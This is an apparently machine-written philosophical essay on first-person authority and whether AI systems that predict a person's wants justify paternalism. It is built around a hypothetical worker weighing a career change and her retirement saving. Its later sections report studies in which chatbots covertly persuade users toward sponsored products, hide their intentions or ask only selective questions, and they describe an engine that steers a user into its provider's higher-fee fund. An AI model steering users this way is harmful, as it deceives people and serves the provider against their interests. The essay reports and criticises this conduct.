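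According to the main rival view, self-knowledge rests on evidence, like any other knowledge. Peter Carruthers proposes that people understand their own minds with the same system that evolved for understanding others. It interprets sensory data, including the words people hear in their heads, in light of the situation. Quassim Cassam also holds that people work out their beliefs and desires by interpretation, and adds that even knowing one's pains can take effort. In Krista Lawlor's example, a woman called Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" run through her mind. She can't tell whether this is a real longing or a daydream. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that it makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child.

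If the rival view is right, Marta's advantage over a user model is that she has more evidence, since only she can hear her silent speech or feel her dread on a Sunday evening. That advantage may be large, but it is one of degree, and it shrinks whenever she types such a thought into an assistant. Whether a system knows her wants better than she does would then be an empirical question that better studies could answer.

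Agentialists reply that a person who relied only on evidence would be a stranger to her own beliefs. *Understanding baseless self knowledge* considers an expert who reasons that she judges a third world war to be coming, that people's judgements usually express their beliefs, and that she therefore probably believes it. The philosopher Matthew Boyle said that, given this kind of report, he would "demand to speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer". The expert may be accurate, but she is describing her belief instead of expressing it. If Marta told her friend that the pattern of her messages suggested she wanted to leave, the friend would reasonably ask what she herself thought about leaving.

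The agentialist's main difficulty is explaining how control over something amounts to knowledge of it. A man knows where his dog is only if his belief depends on where the dog is, and deciding that the dog is in the garden won't put it there. Marta can likewise resolve to care more about independence and find that she doesn't. *Mental agency and rational subjectivity* (2023) accepts that people do more than observe their own minds but doubts that mental agency can explain how they know what they believe.

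Another weakness is that thinking about the job now won't tell Marta whether she wanted to leave last autumn, and may mislead her if she reads today's conclusion back into the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar objection about the present, that considering a question may produce a new belief instead of revealing the one the person already had. A log of Marta's messages could easily be a better guide than she is to what she wanted in October. The agentialist can accept this, since Marta's special position concerns only what she can still make up her mind about.

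Doubters cite the stocking shoppers, but agentialists can cite them too. Keeling (2018), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that people invent reasons for their choices because, as rational agents, they think they are obliged to know the basis of their attitudes. This plausibly explains why the shoppers answered at all, but people can feel an obligation and fail to meet it, as the shoppers did.

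The two accounts may apply to different cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "pluralism" for the view that people know different mental states in different first-personal ways. This seems the most plausible description of Marta. She knows that she dreads Mondays because she feels it. She could imagine her last day and discover, as Katherine did, that she would miss her colleagues. But she has to decide whether independence is worth a smaller pension.

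### Asking an algorithm about oneself

Many people would find it odd to ask software what they want. The philosopher Casey Doyle (2024), in *Listening to algorithms*, explains this unease by comparing it with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. For example, a court might consult software that uses the outcomes of people with similar records to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The defendant can protest "I am not those people" even if the estimate is accurate for the group. Critics of patient preference predictors have objected to statistics on similar grounds.

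Doyle thinks agentialism can justify this feeling, presumably because if Marta's wants depend partly on her making up her mind, she can make herself an exception by deciding differently. She can't do that with her blood group. This applies even when a system relies on her own records instead of other people's, since her past decisions don't settle her next one.

But other people don't have to ignore someone's record just because she is free to decide against it. Suppose Marta has announced her resignation three times in eleven years and stayed each time. She can still decide to leave, and she would be wrong to treat her record as having decided for her. But the friend who offered the loan has to plan around what she will do, and can sensibly give the record more weight than a fourth announcement. Agentialism explains why a forecast can't replace Marta's deliberation, but it doesn't settle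 whether other people should rely on the forecast.

Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, disputes the popular claim that algorithms will soon know people better than they know themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that Google would, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned of it. Razinsky distinguishes several meanings of "better". Algorithms might know what people want before they do, know more about them, be less biased, or be able to influence them without their noticing. Razinsky grants that much of this is probably correct but gives two reasons why it doesn't amount to knowing people better than they know themselves.

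One of Razinsky's reasons is that self-understanding is a continuing effort to make sense of one's own experience, not a stock of facts. What happens to people matters to them because it is happening to them. If Marta's manager praises her, the praise mixes with her guilt about leaving the team short and memories of earlier jobs. A system that reads her email has a record of the praise, but nothing is at stake for the system. Razinsky's other reason is that people's ignorance of themselves is part of what they are like, so a system that bypassed all their blind spots would not know them as the people they are.

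Razinsky seems right that a system predicting what a person values is not doing a better version of what the person does in knowing it. It doesn't follow that what the system knows is less useful when the person has to choose. A surveyor's report is very different from having lived in a house, but someone deciding whether to sell may still need it. Marta's failure to notice that she is afraid of her manager may well be part of who she is, but she could still choose better if somebody pointed out the fear.

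The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger, writing in 2024 about health trackers, genetic tests and online profiling, argued that technology gives people plenty of impersonal self-knowledge, meaning facts about themselves that an outsider could also know. But she argued that the form in which this information arrives tends to hinder critical self-knowledge, which requires people to examine and question what they learn. A score for how much Marta values security gives her little to question. If she could see the messages behind the score, she could object that she wrote most of them in the month her mother was ill.

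### Whether first-person authority can be defined

*Do algorithms know better?* (iHub, 2024) describes a Dutch research project on the tensions between algorithmic and first-person authority. The project starts from the observation that algorithms increasingly know what people want or plan to do, which it says puts pressure on the liberal idea that individuals "know best". But knowing best is different from having first-person authority, and philosophers disagree about what first-person authority is.

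Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- **Epistemic privilege:** a person's beliefs about their own mind are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other people's minds.
- **Peculiar method:** a person forms beliefs about their own mind in a way that nobody else could use.
- **Authority:** when a person says what state of mind they are in, their words have a standing that they lack when the person talks about somebody else's mind.

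None of these implies the others. For example, someone might have a private way of looking inward that usually misleads them. A system that knew Marta's wants better than she does would not directly contradict any of the three. Even the first compares her self-knowledge with her knowledge of others, while the best-judge premise compares it with others' knowledge of her.

The philosopher Fleur Jongepier holds that first-person authority can survive a lack of self-knowledge, and Doyle's distinctions show how this is possible. But if people were often wrong about their own minds and a more accurate source were available, deferring to them would need a justification other than accuracy. The agentialist can appeal to people's responsibility for their attitudes. Others, in a tradition often associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, treat the authority as part of the social practice of talking about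 minds. On this view, someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "No, you don't" has normally misunderstood how such talk works.

Donald Davidson defined first-person authority as a presumption that what people say about their own minds is true. This definition runs into trouble because listeners may be entitled to presume the truth of almost anything people tell them. If Simon says that the train is cancelled, a listener with no reason to doubt him can believe him, so what he says about his own mind has no special authority. If listeners instead need independent evidence before they can trust anyone about anything, many statements about one's own mind would have no presumption in their favour either. Wolfgang Barz argued in 2018 that attempts to define first-person authority end up either false or too trivial to interest philosophers.

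Doyle's solution is to look at what it takes to overturn the presumption. Suppose someone says that a friend, Tom, is upset because the Houston Astros lost. A listener who knows that Tom doesn't follow baseball can reject this without knowing how the speaker came to be wrong. But if the speaker says "I want a cup of coffee," Doyle thinks that knowing the speaker never drinks coffee is not enough to reject the claim. The listener also needs evidence for an explanation of how the speaker has gone wrong, for example that they are drunk, deceiving themselves, or trying to fit in with coffee drinkers.

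By this definition, software that infers motives, like the program that took screenshots of people's work, is a greater threat to first-person authority than software that only predicts choices. Suppose Marta says that she wants to leave, and a highly accurate system predicts that on reflection she will say she doesn't. By Doyle's standard, the prediction alone would not justify rejecting what she says, because it doesn't explain how she has gone wrong. The system's workings may not explain it either, since, as Razinsky points out, it is impossible to make sense of what an inner layer of a neural network may represent. A less accurate system could give better grounds for rejecting what she says if it had evidence that she talks about leaving only on days when she has argued with her manager.

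Barz (2023), in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, replies that Doyle's definition is either too strong or too weak. Barz imagines a listener who has watched too many conspiracy videos and concludes from odd blinking that aliens have tampered with the coffee drinker's brain. The listener has an explanation, but rejecting the coffee drinker's word because of it would be irresponsible. Doyle can avoid this case by requiring that the evidence really support the explanation.

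Barz then adapts an example from Eric Schwitzgebel. Ralph, a philosophy professor, says he believes that men and women are equally intelligent, but he consistently treats women as less able. The overwhelming evidence that his statement is false fits two explanations equally well. He could be lying to protect his reputation or deceiving himself to protect his self-image. If listeners need evidence for one particular explanation before rejecting his statement, they have to take Ralph at his word, which is absurd. If they need only evidence that there is some explanation, the requirement adds nothing, because every false statement has some cause.

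There may be a reading between these. Doyle could require evidence that one of a few explanations of the right kind, such as insincerity or self-deception, is true, without requiring listeners to know which. Ralph's listeners would meet this requirement. Barz might answer that nearly all false statements about one's own mind have one of these causes, so the extra requirement would rarely matter in practice.

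Benjamin Winokur suggested instead that what people say about themselves gives listeners more justification than what a third party says about them. Barz tests this with an example in which Herold hears that Susan has a toothache, either from her or from Peggy. To be fully sure, Herold would need the same further evidence in both cases, such as a groan, a decayed tooth and a brain scan, so Barz concludes that the two statements must have given him equal justification. Barz also thinks Susan's word would count for no more than Peggy's if Susan were laughing and biting into an apple, and her teeth and the scan were normal.

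This is less convincing for the scan than for the apple. Brain scans for pain depend on people's reports of pain, so using a scan to discredit such reports in general would undermine the evidence for the scan itself. A scan could still be evidence against Susan's report on one occasion. The same applies to a user model that learned what people want from their answers to survey questions.

Doyle has continued the discussion in the paper *Might Technology Undermine First-Person Authority?*, according to Doyle's list of publications. Ning Fan responded in 2025 with *Why AI is not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds*, and Doyle has written a reply.

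If Barz is right, Marta's statement that she wants to leave has the same standing as any honest witness's testimony, and her friend can weigh it against a forecast as one piece of evidence against another. She would still usually be a good witness. Her friend would have another reason to listen to her, because "Do you want to leave?" is often partly a request that she make up her mind, which only she can do.

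### Tastes, lapses and self-deception

How much of Marta's decision the agentialist argument covers depends on what she is trying to know.

| What Marta says | Can she settle it by considering reasons? | Who might know better |
|---|---|---|
| "I like planting more than paperwork." | No, she finds out by doing both | Possibly a system with a record of how she reacted |
| "I dread Mondays." | No, she feels it | Marta |
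| "I usually back out of big changes." | No, it depends on her record | A system with the record |
| "I intend to leave by June." | Largely, because she forms the intention by deciding | Marta on the intention, possibly a system on whether she will keep it |
| "Independence matters more to me than my pension." | Largely, if she has thought it through | Marta, unless she is deceiving herself |

Reasons have little effect on tastes. Nobody could argue Marta into enjoying the smell of compost, although she might come to enjoy it. This narrows the argument, because "Do I want to leave?" often means "Would I like it?" People choosing a career, a home or a partner are partly trying to work out what they will enjoy, and the studies of affective forecasting showed that Marta has no special authority about that. She can decide whether an enjoyable but insecure life is worth having, but she can't decide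 whether she would enjoy it.

Critics of Moran object that his argument makes people sound too reflective, since few attitudes come from deliberation. The agentialist doesn't have to claim that most do. Someone with an irrational fear of flying never decided to be afraid, but can still sensibly ask whether there is anything to be afraid of. There is no such question to ask about a tickle. Marta may have absorbed her preference for independence from her mother without thinking, but she too can ask whether independence is worth what she gives up for it, and her answer can change how much she cares about it.

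Sometimes the answer a person reaches doesn't change what they believe. Brie Gertler gives an example, which Barz discusses, of Nick, who grew up believing that spilled salt brings bad luck. He now thinks this is superstition. If he considers whether salt brings bad luck, he will say no and conclude that he doesn't believe it. But whenever he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. He learns that he still holds the belief by imagining a spill and noticing his reaction, though anyone who had watched him at dinner could have known it before he did.

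Self-deception makes Nick's problem harder, because the person has a motive for not noticing. Suppose Marta says that she values independence most but has found an excuse to refuse every chance of it. Her brother or an assistant might notice her fear of insecurity before she does, and she might even accept their evidence for it. But she would then know about the fear only as a biographer would, and would still have to ask whether it is reasonable. If she concludes that it isn't, she may gradually lose it, or find that she needs help with it. An outsider can know that she has the fear, but she has to judge for herself whether she should keep it.

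Accepting evidence about oneself also carries a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, though in fact she trusts her. The man in the study of AI portraits who decided that he didn't care about national security could have made the same mistake. But if the AI's reasoning led him to ask how much security mattered, and he concluded that it mattered little, he had changed his mind, and his new answer was correct. For the rival view, only the portrait's accuracy matters. For the agentialist, it also matters how he came to agree with the portrait, which his questionnaire score can't show.

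Weakness of will is the hardest case for the idea that people settle what they want by deciding. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can't rely on this resolution as one relies on a locked door, because it lasts only as long as the gambler keeps endorsing it. Realism about one's record then conflicts with responsibility for one's decisions, and people can use either to evade the other. If Marta promised to repay her friend out of her first year's earnings, she would evade her record by saying that her three false starts no longer counted. She would evade her responsibility by saying that the odds of another false start were 90% and the friend should plan accordingly.

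Forecasts and decisions can also affect each other. A person who expects to give in may decide to give in now, in a controlled way. Each lapse adds to the record and makes the next one easier to forecast, until the person's decisions look like a poor guide to anything. A system that showed Marta its forecast every morning could speed this up. But people can also use a forecast to support a decision, as the participants in the phone experiment did when they set limits because they expected to overuse their apps.

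A system may therefore be much better than Marta at predicting whether she will leave, but because of the inversion problem, its prediction doesn't tell her friend whether she wants to. Agentialism gives Marta's words a role in telling fear from contentment, but after she has made three announcements, her friend may want her to show that she means what she says. If McGeer is right that people become reliable about themselves by living up to what they say, Marta has lost some of that reliability.

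### From one's values to one's good

Suppose Marta has thought carefully, is not deceiving herself, and says that independence matters more to her than security. Whether she also has authority about what would make her life go well depends on how her values and her good are connected. Goodin's point that special access to one's own mind doesn't bring authority over one's interests applies here too, though the three accounts of a person's good differ on how far it applies.

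According to hedonism, her authority over her values gives her almost no authority over her good. Deciding that independence matters most doesn't settle how she will feel in February with no clients. Suppose she would average 5 out of 10 in the payroll office and 4.5 as a designer, with 7 for half the year and 2 for the other half. Leaving would then be slightly worse for her, however sincerely she values independence. Her values matter only through their effect on her feelings, for example if pride in her own business makes the winters easier. A system that could forecast her feelings more accurately than she can would know more about her good than she does.

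Desire theories bring Marta's values and her good much closer together. If her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and she partly settles what she wants by making up her mind, then she partly settles what is good for her, which no forecaster can do in her place. But if only well-informed desires count, she can't settle those by making up her mind without the relevant facts.

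Suppose an assistant has figures showing that most new garden designers in Marta's town give up within two years, and predicts that she would want to stay in her current job if she knew this. The prediction is about how she would decide, so the assistant needs to know what she cares about as well as the figures. Showing her the figures is a simple way to test it. If she understands them and still wants to leave, the prediction was wrong, unless she is also missing something else. Knowing more facts therefore gives an outsider an advantage over Marta only until she learns them too, except when she can't take them in because there is no time or the material is too technical.

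Sometimes Marta could choose either option even if she were fully informed. Suppose the assistant gives a 60% chance that she would choose to leave once she knew everything relevant. More data might not reduce the remaining uncertainty, because there may be no fact about what she would want until she weighs the options. The agentialist argument is strongest for a desire theorist in such cases, because Marta's decision helps make one of the options better for her. But if her later desires also count, her authority is limited, since she can't settle now what she will want at sixty.

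On objective accounts, some things are good for Marta whether or not she values them, so she can be completely clear about her values and still be mistaken about her good. Her choices and values still matter to her good, however. If running her own life is one of these goods, making the decision herself is part of what makes her life go well. Some of the other goods also require her to care about them, as Goodin argued about friendship, so her values help determine which goods she can have. Even so, she may rank the goods incorrectly, for example by underrating her friends in the payroll office, and her brother may see the mistake.

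A system that predicts Marta's choices has no advantage over her here either. It could forecast how many hours she would spend with friends in each job and how her blood pressure would change. But to conclude that one life was better for her, somebody would have to decide how much friendship is worth compared with health or achievement, and a record of her choices can't settle that. If the objective account is correct, her sincere statement that she would rather have the garden business can't settle it either, because she could value the wrong thing most.

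## What would follow for paternalism if a system knew better

Some questions about a person's good depend more on facts than on values. Almost everyone wants enough to live on in old age, and how much they should save for it depends largely on pay, prices and investment returns. Suppose Marta puts 3% of her salary into the hospital's savings plan, and a system with her pay records, her bank statements and the histories of millions of other savers predicts that 8% would make her life go better. Suppose too that the system is right about this kind of question more often than she is. The best-judge premise would then be false for her retirement saving, but that alone wouldn't settle what the hospital may do.

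### Sunstein's case for choice engines

Cass Sunstein thinks the hospital may steer her, as long as she can still choose otherwise. He made the proposal briefly in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and at length in *Brave New World?* (2024), which a law journal published in 2025. A choice engine takes in facts about a person and returns a recommendation. Sunstein is mainly interested in engines that use AI to steer people towards what they would choose with enough information and no behavioural biases.

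Sunstein's case starts from the costs that people impose on their future selves, which he calls internalities. One cause is present bias, or caring less about one's future than a reasonable allowance for time and risk would justify. He cites a study in which car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel savings at only 16 to 39 cents. But he also cites research finding that buyers pay close attention to fuel costs, and he says present bias has to be demonstrated.

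Labels, taxes and bans are crude remedies because people differ. Calorie labels seem to have less effect on people who struggle with self-control, the people regulators most want to help. Home energy reports save households money on average, yet some people would pay not to receive them. An intervention can therefore improve the average choice and still leave people worse off overall. A system that knew who was saving too little could steer only those people.

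In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein connects this to Mill and Hayek, who defended free choice partly because choosers know things that outsiders don't. *Brave New Nudge* (2026), Brendan McCord's reply for the Cosmos Institute, summarises the next step in Sunstein's argument, which is that this defence weakens because AI can know more than a person does about her biases, the gaps in her information and what she will want next year. Sunstein still wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, because they care about different things.

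For retirement saving, he describes engines that differ in how paternalistic they are. One might just list suitable plans. Another might enrol each employee in the plan most likely to suit them and let them opt out, or add extra clicks and "are you sure?" questions for anyone who picks a plan with high fees. The most paternalistic would allow only one plan.

Sunstein warns that the engine he proposes could be as crude as a label if it relies on a few facts, such as age and income. It may have biases, including some nobody has named yet. Its designers may want people's money or time and not care about their welfare. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it listed ten tactics, such as quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price. He suggests the law could ban hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than others on the same menu.

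The warning about bias looks justified. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites experiments in which AI agents were more influenced than people by how choices were laid out, and *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary features of online interfaces also influence them. An engine that compared pension funds for Marta might favour one because of how a website displayed it.

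Personal data may also help less than Sunstein hopes. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a trial in which 204 adults with obesity and abnormal blood-sugar control ate either a diet that an algorithm tailored to their predicted blood-sugar responses or a standard low-fat diet. After six months, the tailored-diet group had lost 3.26% of their weight and the low-fat group 4.31%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the algorithm predicted people's blood sugar better than they could, its diet did not help them lose more weight than the standard one.

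### McCord's reply

McCord accepts that a choice engine might do everything Sunstein promises, and he thinks that success would be its greatest danger. Sunstein remarks that "the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and McCord complains that Sunstein then attends only to the words. Mill also valued choosing because it trains judgement. Someone who accepted an engine's advice on every important decision for ten years would keep all her options and might do well each time. But she would no longer be able to tell good advice from bad, so her freedom to refuse the engine's advice would mean little.

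McCord cites a 2025 study of high-school students by Bastani and others. Using ChatGPT raised the students' marks on practice work by 48%, yet when they had to sit an exam without its help, they did 17% worse. But the students were doing the assignments to learn, and few people choose a pension for that reason. Marta might make such a choice five times in her life and not see the results for decades, so it gives her little practice. She gets more from deciding what to eat at ten at night, because she does it daily and can feel the effects by morning. So McCord's argument is stronger against engines that take over everyday choices than against those that handle rare and technical ones.

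In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein notes that many people would rather leave their health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and that insisting they choose can itself be paternalistic. McCord doesn't propose forcing anyone to choose, but if Marta would rather spend her evenings designing gardens than comparing funds, an employer who withheld the engine to protect her judgement would be steering her for her own good.

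McCord is more convincing about what happens if the engine changes. Someone who has stopped weighing its advice would have trouble noticing when it begins to serve its owner, because deferring to it feels the same before and after.

His other main argument concerns the informed, unbiased chooser whose decisions the engine is supposed to reproduce. Someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and McCord thinks it will necessarily be the engine. His example is a person who eats sensibly all day and then overeats at 10pm. The late eating could be a failure of self-control, or it could be a pleasure she has every right to prefer to being thinner.

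According to *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, researchers who track eating in daily life typically define a lapse as a departure from the healthy eating the person intended, so the person supplies the standard. But anyone who uses this definition already assumes that what she intended at breakfast counts for more than what she wanted at ten that night.

The assumption is harder to spot in retirement saving because it looks like arithmetic. Suppose Marta can spend $100 now or have $400 in thirty years. If she discounts the future at 4% a year, the $400 is worth about $123 to her today, and she should save. At 6% it is worth about $70, and she should spend. An engine with the lower rate built in would classify her spending as a bias, while one with the higher rate would classify it as sensible. Sunstein openly assumes that rational people count the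 well-being of their future selves as their own, and he allows for some discounting. Most people would probably agree with him, but this is an ethical assumption, and it doesn't settle the rate.

Marta could set the rate herself, but McCord would answer that after years of the engine's advice, her own standard may have come from the engine. Something like this happened in some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, where users frequently adopted Claude's language and rules as their own standards. The study can't show whether users kept those standards afterwards, so McCord's prediction of drift over many years remains untested.

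### What the provider wants

Mill's argument also assumed that people care more about their own good than outsiders do. His argument doesn't settle who decides better when an engine's provider knows more and Marta cares more.

Suppose Marta has $50,000 and would leave it in an account that pays 2% a year. The engine correctly concludes that a fund growing at 5% would suit her better. Two such funds are available. An independent one charges 0.2% a year, and one that belongs to the engine's provider charges 1%.

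| Where the money goes | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|
| The account Marta would choose | $74,300 |
| The provider's own fund | $109,600 |
| The cheaper fund | $127,700 |

If the engine steers her into the provider's fund, she ends up $35,300 better off than if she had decided alone, but $18,100 worse off than with an equally knowledgeable adviser who wanted what she wants. A self-interested outsider can therefore improve on a person's own decision, but only while their interests roughly align. If the provider earned most from funds that lost money, it could use the same knowledge of Marta to sell her those.

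Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far a chatbot can move people's choices on someone else's behalf. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalogue, and secretly picked a fifth of the titles at random as "sponsored". With a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned people and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% did, and hardly anyone could say which books it had promoted.

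Participants could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the steering, the share who kept them fell by only about five percentage points. People's satisfaction with a choice doesn't show that whoever steered them had their good in mind, though a company could present it as proof that its advice was good. In this study, the researchers had chosen the sponsored titles at random, so there was no reason to expect them to suit people better than the other books.

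A provider's interest can also affect what its system learns. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine an assistant that asks mainly about the qualities a sponsored product is strongest in. A pension engine might ask Marta whether she values experienced fund managers and never ask whether she minds high fees. She would answer truthfully, and the engine would recommend the fund that best fitted her answers. The simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

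Companies have so far been cautious. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that in May 2026, ChatGPT's advertisements appeared below its answers and were clearly labelled. The chatbot in the book experiment, by contrast, was instructed to persuade. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should keep showing alternatives and admitting when nothing available meets a customer's needs, even if merchants find it poor at selling.

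Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests users might add, and the most effective one made ten open-source models recommend sponsored products 47 times less often on average. But people who trust the advice have no reason to add such a request.

The philosopher Benjamin Lange would hold providers to a stricter standard. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), he argues that developers owe a duty of loyalty to people who rely on their assistants over a long period, much as trustees do to the people whose money they manage. A trustee who invests that money in a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because she based her decision partly on her own interest. By this standard, the provider that steered Marta into its own fund wronged her, even though she gained $35,300.

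Lange thinks developers must remove such conflicts or keep them from influencing decisions that affect users, or else stop the activity. He limits the duty to assistants that people use over time, partly because legal scholars have objected that a general version for digital platforms would be hard to enforce and might crowd out stronger regulation.

### Knowing better and having a right to decide

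Suppose instead that a charity with nothing to sell runs the engine, knows more about Marta's savings than she does, and wants only her good. According to the philosopher David Estlund, this still doesn't give it the right to decide for her. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He is writing about political power, but he compares it with medicine, where a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from expertise.

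In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), Estlund suggests that people may sometimes interfere with a person's choices when that person's competence is below some threshold and interference would prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. Children are the obvious example. He adds that nobody may interfere with a quite competent person merely because of their own greater competence.

Suppose Marta makes a sound decision about her savings 80% of the time and the engine does so 95% of the time. If 80% is enough to count as competent, the charity may not overrule her just because the engine does better. Now take a man with advanced dementia who decides soundly 20% of the time, and whose daughter does so 70% of the time. She is a worse judge than the engine but may have permission to step in, because her father falls below the threshold for competence. A better user model would make interference less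 likely to be mistaken, but it would not make Marta less competent.

It is hard to say where the threshold should be. Estlund raises a similar problem about voting when he asks why it is right to exclude children for lack of competence but wrong to set the bar higher. If engines could reliably prevent mistakes that ruin the old age of many ordinary adults, some people would surely argue for a higher bar for managing one's own savings. A strict consequentialist would not want a threshold at all, and would overrule Marta whenever doing so made her life go better. To persuade a strict consequentialist not to overrule her, one would have to show that it would not make her life better, either because the engine can't tell which of her decisions are mistakes or because running her own life is part of her good.

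Marta's consent could permit the engine to refuse her requests, even though its knowledge does not. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systems that people authorise to align their immediate actions with their higher goals with systems whose designers impose those goals. If Marta tells the engine in January to refuse any request to cut her contributions before December, then its refusal in June is not paternalism, because she agreed to it. Given Mill's doubts about irrevocable commitments, it would be safer to let her cancel with a month's notice.

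### Telling, setting a default and overriding

The hospital could tell Marta the engine's conclusion about the 8%, enrol her at 8% unless she objects, or take 8% from her pay whatever she says. How much the engine needs to know depends on what people can do when it is wrong.

Suppose the system picks out 100 employees who save 3% and who, by its estimate, should save 8%. Those it is right about would each gain one point from the change, and those it is wrong about would each lose one, perhaps because they need the money to pay off a debt. People have some idea of which group they belong to. If the hospital only tells them the estimate, 40% of those who would gain make the change, along with 10% of those who would lose. If 8% is the default, 90% of those who would gain stay with it, along with 50% of those who would lose. These figures are invented to show how the uses differ.

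| People the engine is right about | Telling | Default | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | +25 | +48 | +40 |
| 90 of 100 | +35 | +76 | +80 |

Telling people does more good than harm if the engine is right about more than 20 of them, and setting a default does more good than harm if it is right about more than 36. Overriding is better than the default only if the engine is right about more than 83.

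Overriding people requires so much more accuracy because it changes the result only for those who would have opted out. When the engine is right about 70 of 100 employees, 22 would opt out of the default, and 15 of them would be right to. The engine is therefore right about only 32% of those who disagree with it. Nearly all the studies of user models report accuracy across all users' choices, but to justify overriding people, a system would have to be right about most of those who still object after hearing its reasons.

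Informing Marta requires the least knowledge. The engine needs a true and relevant fact, such as what income her current contributions would buy at 68, but it doesn't need to know what she values. Mill allowed unasked advice, so the hospital can volunteer this fact. But the book experiment suggests that a "sponsored" label is not enough protection when the adviser has something to sell, so Marta should be able to check the figures elsewhere.

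Setting a default requires knowing what suits most of the people who will never change it. Employers have known enough to do this without any user model. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites a study in which automatic enrolment raised new hires' participation in American retirement plans from 49% to 86%. According to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, a 2022 law requires most new American workplace plans to enrol employees automatically.

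The long-run benefits are smaller than the enrolment figures suggest. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run, partly because people change jobs and withdraw the money. When the default was to increase contributions over time, only 40% of employees went along with the first increase, so many people evidently do reject defaults. In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, the economist Alicia Munnell concludes from the study that these policies still help and do little harm.

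With a user model, the hospital could set a different default for each person. For example, it could leave Marta at 3% if the engine had learned that she needs cash to start her business. The drawback is that Marta may never learn that her colleagues have different defaults, or why, whereas a default that applies to everyone is easy to see and argue about. She also needs an easy way to opt out, and to know about it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related argument that having the final say over whether to use what an assistant produces doesn't by itself give people control over what it does on their behalf.

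Overriding Marta would be much harder to justify. The engine would have to be right in most cases where she still disagreed, and the gains would have to outweigh her loss of control over her own money. If Estlund is right, she would also have to be below the threshold of competence or have agreed to the arrangement. Compulsory state pensions do override people, but their defenders can argue that they protect taxpayers from having to support those who saved nothing. They also apply to everyone, while the hospital would be singling Marta out because of a prediction about her.

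Suppose Marta rejects the 8% because she plans to leave in the spring and needs the money for tools and a van. If the engine lacked this information, it should revise its advice. If it had the information and still recommends 8%, the hospital could show her the reasons, in case she has misjudged the cost. If she understands them and still refuses, the only remaining question may be whether running her own business is worth a poorer old age, and the engine's knowledge of pensions doesn't make it a better judge of that.
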